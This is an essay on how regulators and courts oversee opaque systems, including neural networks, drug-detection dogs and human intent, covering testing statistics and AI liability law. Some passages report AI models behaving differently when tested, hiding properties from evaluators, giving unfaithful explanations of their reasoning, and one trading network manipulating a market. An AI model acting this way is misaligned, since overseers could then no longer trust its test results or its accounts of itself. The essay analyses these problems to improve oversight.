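# How regulators and courts oversee systems they cannot understand from the inside

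## What it means to oversee a system without understanding it

An opaque system, or black box, is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot follow. Overseers (regulators, courts and auditors with the authority to permit, forbid, correct or punish) routinely deal with such systems. Juries decide what defendants intended without seeing into their minds. Medicines agencies license drugs whose action in the body researchers cannot fully explain. More recently, overseers have had to deal with neural networks, computer programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical settings. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, adjusts these settings until the program performs well.

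A system's mechanism is the internal process by which it turns an input into an output. An overseer who cannot follow the mechanism can still judge the system solely by what it does, a practice known as outcome-based oversight. Lawyers, engineers and AI researchers disagree about how far this can go, partly because they fail to distinguish between different kinds of opacity and different kinds of rule.

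### Where opacity comes from

In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman separates three sources of opacity. A system may be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, as a company does when it hides its code from competitors. It may be too technical for the overseer to understand, though a specialist could explain it. And some systems can't be explained even by specialists. When Google's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, its own programmers could not explain how it had arrived at its strategies.

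The remedy depends on why the system is opaque. If a company is keeping its workings secret, a court can order the company to disclose them. If a judge lacks the expertise to understand it, the judge can call an expert, as judges routinely do. Neither step helps when nobody understands the system, because neither the owner nor the expert can explain it. Chesterman writes that overseers of such systems may need new forms of explanation, or must accept that some machine decisions have no explanation, or must keep some decisions away from machines altogether.

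Mistaking one source of opacity for another leads overseers to the wrong remedy. An order to hand over a neural network produces a long list of numbers that doesn't explain the network's decisions. If an overseer believes a company's claim that "nobody can explain it" when the real obstacle is a trade secret, the overseer gives up a remedy that would have worked.

Experts cannot always follow older, non-AI software either. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, point out that thousands of intersecting hand-written rules can exceed what a human mind can hold, and that even a readable rule can have effects nobody sees by reading it. Their example is a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months in a row, which may exclude women on maternity leave. An overseer with full access to the mechanism therefore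 still has to look at outcomes.

### Rules about design, results and process

A design standard says how a product must be built, as when a building code fixes the thickness of a wall. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the means to the maker. It might require a wall to hold back a fire for an hour, whatever its material. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, trace this idea to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a Babylonian builder to make a house's walls solid but did not say how. A process standard requires the maker to plan, document and check how it controls risk. A food factory meets such a standard by listing the points where contamination could occur, monitoring them and keeping records for an inspector to read.

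Real rules mix design standards and performance standards. For example, the US Federal Railroad Administration requires passenger train cars to have sections that absorb part of the force of a crash, which is a design standard. It also sets how much of the force those sections must absorb in crash tests, which is a performance standard.

A performance standard is attractive for an opaque system because the overseer can measure the system's results without understanding how it produces them. But some results are hard to measure. Summarising a 2002 workshop of US regulators and academics, Coglianese and Nash contrast smokestack emissions, which an instrument can record continuously, with rare catastrophes such as nuclear accidents. Such events are too rare for regulators to measure performance directly, so they have to predict it with a model. The model contains assumptions about the underlying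 process, such as how people behave when they hear a fire alarm. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion" among firms whose models happened to favour their own plans. For rare disasters, then, a performance standard still requires somebody to trust a model of how the system works. The workshop's organisers also searched for systematic studies of whether performance standards work better than other kinds of rule, and in 2003 they found none.

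Overseers also differ in when they act. Under approval before use, a product must pass a check before anyone may sell or use it, as when an inspector has to pass a new lift before it carries passengers. Under liability after harm, a court decides afterwards who must pay or face punishment. If a customer slips on a wet supermarket floor, for example, the court asks whether the staff should have mopped it. The inspector has to predict how the lift will behave, while the court only has to reconstruct one past event, and much of the argument about black boxes depends on this difference.

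### The case for judging by results

A 2018 leader in The Economist, *Humans may not always grasp why AIs act. Don't panic*, made a strong case for outcome-based oversight. France's digital-economy minister, Mounir Mahjoubi, had said that the government should not use any algorithm whose decisions nobody could explain. The Economist called this an overreaction, because societies already live with human beings, who are also black boxes. Brain scans do not reveal why a person did something. People do offer reasons, but even honest people have limited access to their own minds and often rationalise after the fact. As evidence, the leader argued that if people could explain how they think, programmers could write the steps down instead of training machines by trial and error.

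A court can decide whether someone could have avoided an accident without knowing what went on in a brain, human or artificial. It asks whether a different course of action might reasonably have prevented the mistake. If so, whoever sold the product or runs the system can be held liable. The leader added that people should supervise machines wherever possible, with the power to overrule them, and that regulators should start with light rules and tighten them later if necessary.

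This argument holds up well for the kind of case it describes. To find that a slower car would have stopped in time, a court needs to know about braking distances, not how the driver's brain works. The argument is weaker when the alternative is a change inside the system. To decide whether different training data would have prevented a program's mistake, a court would need to know how the program works, or at least have results from experiments on it. Courts also can compensate people for an accident only after it has happened.

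The American policy writer Dean Ball reaches a related conclusion from the nature of neural networks in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He calls them "emergent orders", the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for things, such as markets, that result from human action but not from human design. Training searches for whatever works, and nothing in the search favours solutions that people can understand. Ball also draws on the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run every step. Someone could know every rule of such a system and still have no explanation of its behaviour shorter than the behaviour itself. Wolfram also suspects that a network forced to be understandable would lose much of its power.

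Ball's evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. Because a network has to compress a vast amount of information, it represents several unrelated concepts in a single unit. By 2024 researchers had identified tens of millions of such concepts in leading models, which Ball took to be a small fraction of the total. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had suggested that researchers might never identify the rarest ones, which he compared to dark matter. Ball concludes that "regulations that expect perfect explainability from neural networks are unlikely to age well."

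Ball's argument depends heavily on the word "perfect". Ball expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable, and the argument does not count against requiring partial evidence about a mechanism. Some computations are irreducible, but those relevant to safety may not be. Researchers in interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, are less resigned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) agree that present explanations are often incomplete, that the methods scale poorly to large models, and that finding a mechanism does not automatically make it controllable. But they regard these as open challenges, not fundamental barriers. On either view, a law requiring a full explanation today would effectively ban these systems.

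### The case for knowing the mechanism

The opposing view is that a test result supports conclusions about untested conditions only if we know what causes the result. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about AI. Engineers can use one car crash test to predict what happens in crashes at lower speeds because they know the physical causes. But nobody knows which variables determine a large neural network's output, so a good score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) puts no limit on what the network may do outside the test.

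*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three conditions for using test results to judge how a system will behave in use. The sample must be large enough to show a difference that matters. The test inputs must represent the conditions of use. Success must also carry over to items outside the test, so that a pass is evidence of safety and not just of having learned to pass.

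The condition about sample size has an exact form. Suppose a system does harm either at a rate *p* or at half that rate, and an overseer wants to know which. If *n* independent trials produce no harm at all, the odds in favour of the worse rate shrink by the factor

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 trials and *p* at one in a hundred, the factor is about 0.07, so a clean record is strong evidence for the safer rate. With *p* at one in a thousand the factor is 0.77, and at one in ten thousand it is about 0.97, which makes a clean record almost no evidence. Halving the odds takes 138 clean trials when *p* is one in a hundred and about 100,000 when it is one in 70,000. Kaur concludes that tests can certify a good deal about frequent harms and very little about rare ones. The arithmetic is not specific to AI, and it puts numbers on the trouble regulators have with nuclear accidents.

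More testing can fix a small sample, but it cannot by itself satisfy the other two conditions. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out when a causal finding from one setting remains valid in another, a property they call transportability. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that transferring a finding requires a formal justification that accounts for the differences between the two settings. Without some understanding of the causes, an overseer cannot tell which differences matter.

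The same test record can also fit several explanations of how a system works. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs on a test may work in entirely different ways, one relying on features that hold up under new conditions and the other on a shortcut that happens to work on the test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that a finite set of tests can be consistent with several hidden explanations, especially if a system's behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) consider the extreme case in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so the record alone cannot establish that the property is absent.

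Taken literally, though, the opposing thesis is too broad, since it would seem to rule out much of medicine. As Chesterman observes, a sound clinical trial can bring a drug to market even if nobody knows precisely how the drug works. A trial can suffice without that knowledge when its patients resemble those who will later take the drug, because later use is then hardly an untested condition. Seth and Sankarapu themselves accept behavioural evidence for many claims, including that a system has some capability or that its bias stays within stated bounds. The thesis has force where harm is too rare to show up in a trial, where the conditions of use drift from those of the test, or where the system reacts to being tested.

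*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that regulators set explicit boundaries for each approved use, covering tasks, populations, languages, tools and model versions, and require evidence that the tests support use within those boundaries. Developers would not have to explain how the system works internally, but they could not rely on a test result to justify uses that the test didn't cover.

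### Two analogies

People who make these arguments about AI usually reason from something more familiar. The Economist's editorial treats an AI system like a person, whom courts judge by conduct. Regulators who rely on safety tests treat it like a product, which an agency certifies before sale. Each analogy brings in assumptions that are easy to overlook.

Judging people by their conduct works partly because the judge is also a person. A juror who has never met the defendant still knows a great deal about fear, greed, carelessness and what people generally foresee. Defendants can also testify, and the prospect of punishment may influence what they do. An overseer who judges a machine the same way has to ask which of these conditions still hold.

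Certifying a product by testing it assumes that the product sold is the same as the one tested and behaves the same way outside the laboratory. Seth and Sankarapu think testing works in aviation and for medical devices partly because engineers know how such products fail, and because physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. Software can break these assumptions. A developer may change a model after the test, so the result describes an earlier version. Software can also behave differently when it is being checked. Volkswagen wrote code that gamed official emissions tests, and Chesterman recalls that Uber, the ride-hailing company, built a version of its app that identified users who seemed to be working for regulators.

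Overseers have long expected people to behave differently when they know they are being watched. Drivers slow down when they see a police car, and restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced so that staff can't prepare for them. A regulator who thinks of a system purely as a product may not think to take a similar precaution.

Whichever analogy an overseer starts from, the weight that results can bear depends on the answers to four questions:

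1. What did the overseer measure? It may have been the harm itself, or only something that usually goes along with the harm.
2. Could the measured thing, or its maker, adapt to the measurement? A drug cannot tell that it is in a trial, but a person knows about an examination.
3. How did the failure come to light? A fault that the overseer's own checks caught is reassuring in a way that a fault found by a journalist, a rival or a victim is not, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.
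4. Did anyone have to look inside the system to find or prove the failure? If so, it matters whether secrecy, lack of expertise or sheer complexity had stood in the way until then.

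## Human defendants: how courts infer intention from conduct

In 1477 an English judge, Chief Justice Brian, remarked that nobody can try the thought of man, because the devil himself does not know it. The dispute was about a sale of crops that the buyer could inspect and take if he liked them. In Brian's view, the buyer could not rely on having liked them unless he had told the seller.

Four centuries later Lord Justice Bowen was more confident. In the Court of Appeal's 1885 judgment in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, he wrote that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", though very difficult to prove. A company's directors had invited the public to lend it money, and their circular said the loan would pay for building work, horses and vans, and developing the company's fish supply. A lender sued for deceit, which required him to prove that the directors had known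 the statement was false or had not cared whether it was true.

Bowen could not see into the directors' minds any more than Brian could have, so he and his colleagues relied on outward evidence. The company was deep in debt, the directors had discussed its finances at board meetings, and they had made damaging admissions under cross-examination. From this the judges inferred that the real purpose of the loan was to pay urgent debts. Bowen also found two untrue statements about the company's mortgages in the same circular, but he did not treat them as fraud because nothing showed that the directors had made them dishonestly.

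Criminal courts face the same task whenever a crime, such as murder, theft or fraud, requires a particular state of mind (*mens rea*) as well as a particular act.

### Building up intention from circumstances

Few defendants admit to the intention that would convict them, so prosecutors usually rely on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which a jury can infer something that nobody observed. Planning suggests that the act was not an accident. A motive explains why someone would want the result. Repetition makes an accident harder to believe, as when a shopkeeper has a third insured fire in five years. Concealment suggests that the person knew the act was wrong. The defendant may also have stated the purpose outright in emails, memos or recorded calls.

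The case of Michael Coscia, a futures trader, shows how these clues fit together. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) uses it to show how far the ordinary method can reach. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Coscia's program would place a small order that he wanted to complete, for example to sell slightly above the going price, and then place large orders to buy. Other traders' programs reacted as if demand had risen, the price moved up, and the small order went through. Coscia's program cancelled the large orders within a fraction of a second.

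US law calls this "spoofing" and makes it a crime, but only if the trader intended to cancel the orders when he placed them. Honest traders cancel orders all the time. The prosecution therefore had to prove what Coscia had in mind, and it did so with several kinds of evidence:

- **Words.** The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market.
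- **Planning.** Park had built the programs to cancel the large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds, or once the small orders were complete, or as soon as anyone began to fill a large one. A trader who really wants to buy does not withdraw because somebody has started to sell to him.
- **Repetition.** Coscia's ratio of orders to completed trades was about 1,600 per cent. Other traders in the market had ratios of 91 per cent.
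- **Motive and concealment.** He profited from the small orders, and only for as long as other traders took the large ones to be genuine.

Each item has an innocent explanation on its own, but together they were very hard to explain innocently. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction, the first for spoofing by high-speed trading. Bathaee points out that prosecutors will seldom have a witness like Park. If a program spoofed a tenth of the time and traded normally otherwise, its designer could answer any accusation by pointing to hundreds of thousands of legitimate trades.

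Nobody knows how often juries get intention wrong, because no later test can reveal what a defendant was thinking. DNA evidence can show years later that the police arrested the wrong person, but not what the person who committed the act intended. Juries' error rate can't be measured as a laboratory test's can, so courts compensate by controlling how juries reason.

### Inferring intent and presuming it

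People usually intend the obvious results of what they do. English judges turned this common-sense idea into a legal presumption in the early nineteenth century, at first for offences where intention was hard to prove. By the end of the Victorian period, some commentators thought no evidence could rebut it.

A policeman clung to the car of a driver named Smith, who accelerated through traffic until the policeman fell under another vehicle and died. Smith said he had only wanted to shake the man off. The trial judge told the jury to ask what a reasonable man would have expected to happen, and in 1960 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, approved that instruction. Critics objected that this convicted Smith of murder for what somebody else would have foreseen. Parliament changed the rule in 1967, and English juries must now decide from all the evidence what the defendant himself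 intended or foresaw.

The US Supreme Court treated the same problem as a constitutional question in *Sandstrom v Montana* (1979). David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but denied doing so "purposely or knowingly", as Montana's offence of deliberate homicide required. The trial judge told the jury that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts."

The Supreme Court held that jurors could have understood this instruction in two ways. They might have thought they had to find intent once they knew that Sandstrom had acted voluntarily and that death was an ordinary consequence, which would have removed the question of intent from the trial. Or they might have thought they had to find intent unless Sandstrom proved otherwise, which would have moved the burden of proof onto him. The US Constitution requires the prosecution to prove every element of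 a crime beyond reasonable doubt, so the instruction was unlawful on both readings. A judge may still tell jurors that they are free to infer intent from consequences. The prosecution still has to persuade them, and they can reject the inference if the rest of the evidence makes them doubt it.

### Judging conduct without asking about the mind

Much of civil law avoids the problem of inferring intention. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer had built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages. Damp hay can heat up and catch fire by itself, and people warned him repeatedly over several weeks that the rick was dangerous. He said he would "chance it". The rick caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that the jury should have asked whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since he should not suffer for lacking the highest intelligence.

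Chief Justice Tindal rejected this because a standard that followed each person's judgment would be as variable as the length of each person's foot. He held everyone to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence, which is the objective standard of negligence. The jury compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done, and the defendant's thoughts do not affect the result.

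The rule can be hard on people who do their best and fall short, which is one reason it usually leads to compensation rather than prison. Defendants generally pay only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and foreseeability becomes the main point of dispute when an AI system caused the harm.

### What the method borrows from human nature

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that nobody can sue or charge an AI system because it lacks legal personhood, the status that allows people and companies to hold rights and duties. A judge may still need to know whether a trading program was manipulating a market, and may be tempted to work it out as a jury would for a human trader. That method works on people because jurors share the defendant's psychology, defendants can testify, punishment deters, and the person on trial is the person who acted.

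Courts rely on shared psychology to infer intention more than lawyers usually notice. In a judgment that appears in the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Intent and Related Matters*, Chief Justice Burt, an Australian judge, explained that facts which do not distinguish a defendant from other people "require no proof". For example, nobody calls a witness to establish that people fear fire. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane traces this knowledge of other people to common biology, common experiences such as eating and going to school, and an evolved capacity to model other minds, which psychologists call theory of mind.

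Rane argues that the same capacity misleads people about machines. One image classifier appeared to recognise wolves but was detecting snow, because the wolves in its training pictures usually stood in snow. A person who labelled those pictures correctly would know what a wolf was, but anyone who assumed the same of the classifier would wrongly expect it to recognise a wolf indoors. When Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop, Claude stocked it with tungsten cubes. Language models train on human writing and much of their output is humanlike, so people are more likely to assume that the rest will be too. Most of Rane's evidence concerns models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but users have less reason to expect the ones that remain.

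The problem of testimony has changed since 2018, when Bathaee assumed that an opaque AI program could not communicate its reasons at all. Language models now explain themselves readily, but their explanations may not be accurate. Rane relies on experiments in which Miles Turpin and colleagues changed a feature of the prompt unrelated to the question, such as by making every sample answer option A. The models then chose A more often and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern.

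Rane also raises the objection, which The Economist relied on, that people's explanations of their own reasons are unreliable too. Some experiments suggest that people begin to act before the conscious reasoning they later give as the explanation. Rane answers that people can read one another better than they can read a machine. That is true, but cross-examination offers a stronger answer. The directors' answers in the fish company case were valuable because lawyers could compare them with the company's accounts and with one another, because they damaged the people who gave them, and because lying on oath is a crime. A model's explanation of itself has no such backing. Researchers can instead change the model's input and see whether its output changes, as Turpin's team did, which no court can do to a person.

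Punishment is harder to replace. The threat of prison can deter a trader, but it is not clear what would deter a program. Rane warns that treating AI systems as responsible for themselves would create "AI strawmen" that could easily be blamed but not punished. When Air Canada's website chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

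Companies, like AI systems, have no bodies to imprison, so courts attribute to them the acts of their employees or the intentions of their senior officers. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan traces similar arrangements over two thousand years. Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols and, more recently, rivers have all had legal personality, and each acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". An AI agent, by contrast, acts without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in charge. A developer can retrain or withdraw a faulty model, which is more direct than deterring it, but a court has to find the developer first.

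It also becomes uncertain which system acted. A company may have updated its model between the accident and the trial, and thousands of copies may be running at once. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent sets up other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. None of the agents can be a defendant, and the user asked for nothing unlawful.

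Bathaee suggests that if the owner has kept a snapshot of the system as it was at the time, an expert can feed it altered inputs and observe which ones change the result. Without a snapshot, that evidence is gone. Because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, as Rane notes, the experiment may show how often the system misbehaves but not why it did so on the day in question.

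### Where intent and causation break down

Bathaee's main claim is that opaque AI makes two tests used in most of American law unworkable. To show how the intent test fails, he imagines a successor to Coscia's program. A designer gives a neural network market data, news and a Twitter account, and instructs it only to make a profit. It starts to repost news articles around its trades and to place and withdraw orders rapidly. The price of a share crashes, the network profits, and investors sue. In Coscia's case the programmer could explain the rule that cancelled the decoy orders, but here nobody wrote such a rule. The designer wanted only a lawful profit and can honestly say that the reposting came as a surprise. Nobody intended to distort the price, so a test that requires a person to have had that intent cannot be met.

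Other rules depend on a person's grounds for acting. Under US securities law a valuation counts as an opinion, and a wrong opinion is generally unlawful only if the speaker did not believe it or left out important facts about its basis. A bank that publishes house values from a carefully tested AI program can sincerely say it believed them. Someone who claims that a government policy violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection must show discriminatory intent, and an official who follows a program trained on biased records may have none. The claim can then fail before any expert examines the program.

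Causation fails for a related reason. Courts limit liability to foreseeable harm, and Bathaee argues that if the creator of a system cannot foresee what it will do, a reasonable person cannot either. Some claims also require proof of reliance. An investor who sues over a company's false statements has to show that the statements influenced the decision to invest. If an AI program chose the shares, the investor may be unable to show this.

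Bathaee rejects two common remedies, compulsory transparency and strict liability. He argues that compulsory transparency would burden small firms and might be technically impossible. Strict liability, which makes a defendant pay without any fault, is supposed to encourage precautions, but he thinks people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee. He proposes a sliding scale instead. Existing tests would largely still apply where AI only assists a human decision. If the AI acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what limits its makers and users had placed on it, and how closely they watched it.

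The argument about causation is too broad. The farmer Menlove could not have said whether or when his rick would burn, but the test for negligence was whether a prudent person would have seen the danger of fire. A designer who connects a profit-seeking program to a live market and a public account can foresee manipulation in the same general way, without predicting any particular trade.

The argument about intent is stronger, because a person can foresee a risk without intending the harm. But some laws accept indifference in place of intent. The fish company's directors lost because they had at least not cared whether their statement was true, and a designer who ignored clear warnings would be in a similar position. Bathaee's bleakest conclusions also depend on a "strong black box", a system that nobody can analyse even afterwards. He calls this an idealisation, and experts can at least probe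 most real systems by varying their inputs.

### Holding the people behind AI to an objective standard

Courts could avoid the problem of proving intent by not asking about it, as Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They treat an AI program as something that acts on a person's behalf, can do harm and has no purposes of its own. The people and companies that design, train, host or use it are then responsible, and must take reasonable care to reduce the risk. They argue that nobody should be able to lower the standard of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. For instance, a firm that uses AI to manage clients' money would owe them the same very high level of care as a human adviser.

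Ayres and Balkin support this by arguing that, although an objective standard would be simpler, the law considers a person's state of mind to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to show that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the words were, because people who fear punishment for an innocent misjudgment may stop speaking. A program has no liberty to protect and feels no such fear. Users have an interest in receiving information, but Ayres and Balkin note that the law does not excuse a human speaker's deliberate libel just because listeners might want to hear it.

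The other proposal is that courts should, where necessary, presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. This is very close to the jury instruction the Supreme Court struck down in Sandstrom's case, though a program, unlike Sandstrom, cannot be sent to prison. The same problem would arise if prosecutors used the program's presumed intent to convict a human developer, who has the same right as Sandstrom to make the state prove every element of the crime. The proposal is therefore much safer in civil cases than in criminal ones. If an executive did want a program to manipulate a market, prosecutors may be able to prove it in the ordinary way, with emails and testimony from colleagues.

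Ayres and Balkin apply the standard to a defamation lawsuit by Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. They would ask whether the model's designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering outputs, testing and warning users, much as a court asks whether a manufacturer designed a product defectively. They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the model knew the statement was false, or to compare it with a careless journalist. A victim can still lose under an objective standard, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent.

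Some scholars prefer to infer intention from the AI's own behaviour. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and formed strategies that nobody had given them. The paper proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person.

Mukherjee and Chang's approach, which they call Operational Agency, is more explicit about what to look at. A court would examine three observable features of a system and use each as a stand-in for a mental element:

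| What the court observes | What it stands in for |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent |
| Predictive processing | Foresight |
| Safety architecture | Standard of care |

The court would then draw a graph of how developers, companies that adapted or deployed the system, users and other AI systems influenced one another, and divide the blame among the people in it. Mukherjee and Chang describe the result as a legal fiction that lets a court see through the machine to the human choices behind it.

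Safety architecture is the most convincing of the three because an expert can check whether people built it. Goal-directedness is weaker because using it assumes that a goal is visible in behaviour, and thousands of normal trades by Bathaee's trading network would support a different reading. Mukherjee and Chang justify the approach by observing that training shapes AI behaviour around human patterns of decision. Rane thinks that training rewards systems for seeming reasonable, which is a reason to distrust the resemblance.

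### Who could have foreseen the harm

An objective standard still requires that someone could have foreseen the harm, and Rane argues that ordinary people cannot foresee the harm AI causes. Foreseeability grew out of the shared experience that lets people anticipate one another, and this experience is a poor guide to AI. Developers are better placed to foresee the harm because they can run tests on a scale that no customer could, and they already know that their systems will do unexpected things. But they also have the least incentive to look for it, which is the paradox in Rane's title.

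Ayres and Balkin are less forgiving of users. They think a reasonable person who asks a chatbot for damaging material about someone should know that it may invent some, and should check before publishing. The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Most people can learn that chatbots make things up, and a user who ignores this resembles the farmer with his hayrick, but an ordinarily prudent person would not have predicted the tungsten cubes.

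Rane would have courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that AI should not make decisions that carry a significant chance of harming people. Developers would have to rebut these presumptions, which they could do by publishing thorough studies of how their systems behave, letting independent testers try them on a representative range of real uses, and releasing data and code that others can verify. Rane's complaint that the main developers reveal no test results is out of date, since leading laboratories now publish results with their major models. But ordinary negligence rules still discourage testing, because a developer that discovers a danger creates evidence that it could foresee the harm, while one that never tested may try to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Under Rane's presumptions, the developer that never tested would have no evidence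 to defend itself with.

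## Drug-detection dogs: trusting a source that cannot explain itself

Jurors can judge a defendant's reasons partly because they have reasons of their own, but they have much less to go on when a trained dog signals that it smells drugs by sitting down beside a car. Nobody can cross-examine the dog, and its handler can only report what the signal usually means. American courts still let police search cars based on that signal.

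Some police officers call drug dogs "probable cause on four legs" (KUNR, 2017). US police usually need probable cause to search a car without the driver's consent, meaning facts that would make a reasonable person think a search will turn up contraband or evidence of a crime. This is a lower bar than proof, and the Supreme Court has refused to put a number on it. *Probable Cause on a Leash* (Phipps, 2014) cites a survey of 166 federal judges, whose estimates of the probability required averaged about 45 per cent.

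### Two alerts on one truck

In June 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Harris was shaking and breathing fast, had an open can of beer in the cup holder, and refused to let Wheetley search the truck. Wheetley then walked his German shepherd, Aldo, around it. Aldo was trained to signal, or "alert", when he smelled methamphetamine, marijuana, cocaine, heroin or ecstasy, and he alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of those drugs, but he did find 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches, hydrochloric acid and iodine crystals, all ingredients for making methamphetamine. Harris admitted that he regularly made and used it.

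About two months later, while Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again for a broken brake light. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, and this time the search turned up nothing of interest.

Harris asked the trial court to exclude the evidence from the first search. Wheetley said Harris had probably left the smell of methamphetamine on the handle. The judgment in *Florida v Harris* describes gaps in Aldo's credentials. He had taken a 120-hour course with a different handler, and his one-year certificate from a private testing company had expired the year before the first stop, though Florida law did not require one. But since 2005 he and Wheetley had completed a refresher course together and trained for four hours a week, and Aldo always received the higher of two possible marks in the training logs. On patrol, Wheetley recorded only the alerts that led to arrests.

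The Florida Supreme Court ruled for Harris in 2011, holding that prosecutors must always produce a dog's training and certification records, evidence of the handler's experience, and records of the dog's performance in the field, including alerts after which police found nothing. Those records could reveal that a handler prompted alerts, or that a dog could not tell a lingering smell from actual drugs. Under this ruling, an alert could never give probable cause to an officer who did not keep them.

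In 2013 the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that probable cause depends on all the circumstances, not on a checklist that a newly trained dog could never satisfy. She also thought field records were misleading. If a dog fails to alert to a car with drugs in it, nobody searches the car and the miss goes unrecorded. If a dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the drugs may have been too well hidden or too small an amount to find, or they may be gone but have left a smell. In a controlled test, the organisers know where they hid the drugs, so they know which alerts are wrong.

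The Court therefore allowed judges to presume that an alert provides probable cause if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after a controlled test, or if the dog has recently completed a training programme that tested its ability to find drugs. Kagan argued that police have their own reasons to insist on good testing, because inaccurate dogs waste officers' time and put them at unnecessary risk.

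A defendant can challenge the presumption by cross-examining the handler or calling an expert. The defense might argue that the test was too lax, that the officer prompted the dog, or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. Judges may also consider a dog's field history and give it the weight they think it deserves. Harris's trial lawyer attacked only the lapsed certificate and the field record. Harris's later lawyers asked whether the training had included enough blind tests, in which the handler does not know where the drugs are, but the justices declined to consider this because nobody had raised it at trial. The question was a good one because Wheetley had hidden the drugs for the weekly exercises himself.

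### What an alert is worth

A controlled test can measure how often a dog finds drugs that are there and how often it alerts when there are none. To work out the probability that a driver is carrying drugs when the dog alerts, a court also needs to know the base rate, which is the proportion of drivers the dog meets who are carrying drugs.

Suppose that 2 per cent of cars carry drugs, that a dog alerts to 90 per cent of those, and that it also alerts to 5 per cent of the rest. If police take it past 10,000 cars, the result is:

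| | Cars | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying drugs | 200 | 180 |
| Not carrying drugs | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 |

Only 180 of the 670 alerts, about 27 per cent, are correct. The dog alerts to only a small share of innocent drivers' cars, but there are so many innocent drivers that its false alerts outnumber its correct ones.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, separates what the dog contributes from what the road contributes:

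odds after an alert = odds before the alert × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The last factor comes from the test and is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. It raises the odds from 1 to 49 before the alert to 18 to 49 after it, a probability of 27 per cent, as before. If one car in five carried drugs, the same dog with the same certificate would be right about 82 per cent of the time. To reach the judges' average of 45 per cent, slightly more than 4 per cent of cars would have to carry drugs. A certificate cannot establish the share of cars carrying drugs, because that depends on the drivers.

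In 1995 a US appeals court considered a roadblock where police had taken dogs past about 1,450 cars. The dogs alerted to 28 of them, and officers arrested one person for possessing drugs of a kind the dogs could detect. The dogs falsely alerted to fewer than 2 per cent of the cars, which is a very good rate, but Phipps points out that about 96 per cent of the searches that followed were fruitless.

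Field records leave out misses, as Kagan says, but misses are irrelevant to a driver whose car the dog has alerted to. Probable cause depends on the chance that such a car contains drugs. The share of alerts that lead to a find estimates that chance directly and already includes the base rate. Kagan's point about hidden drugs is stronger, because a search can miss drugs that are in the car, so field records will make dogs look somewhat worse than they are.

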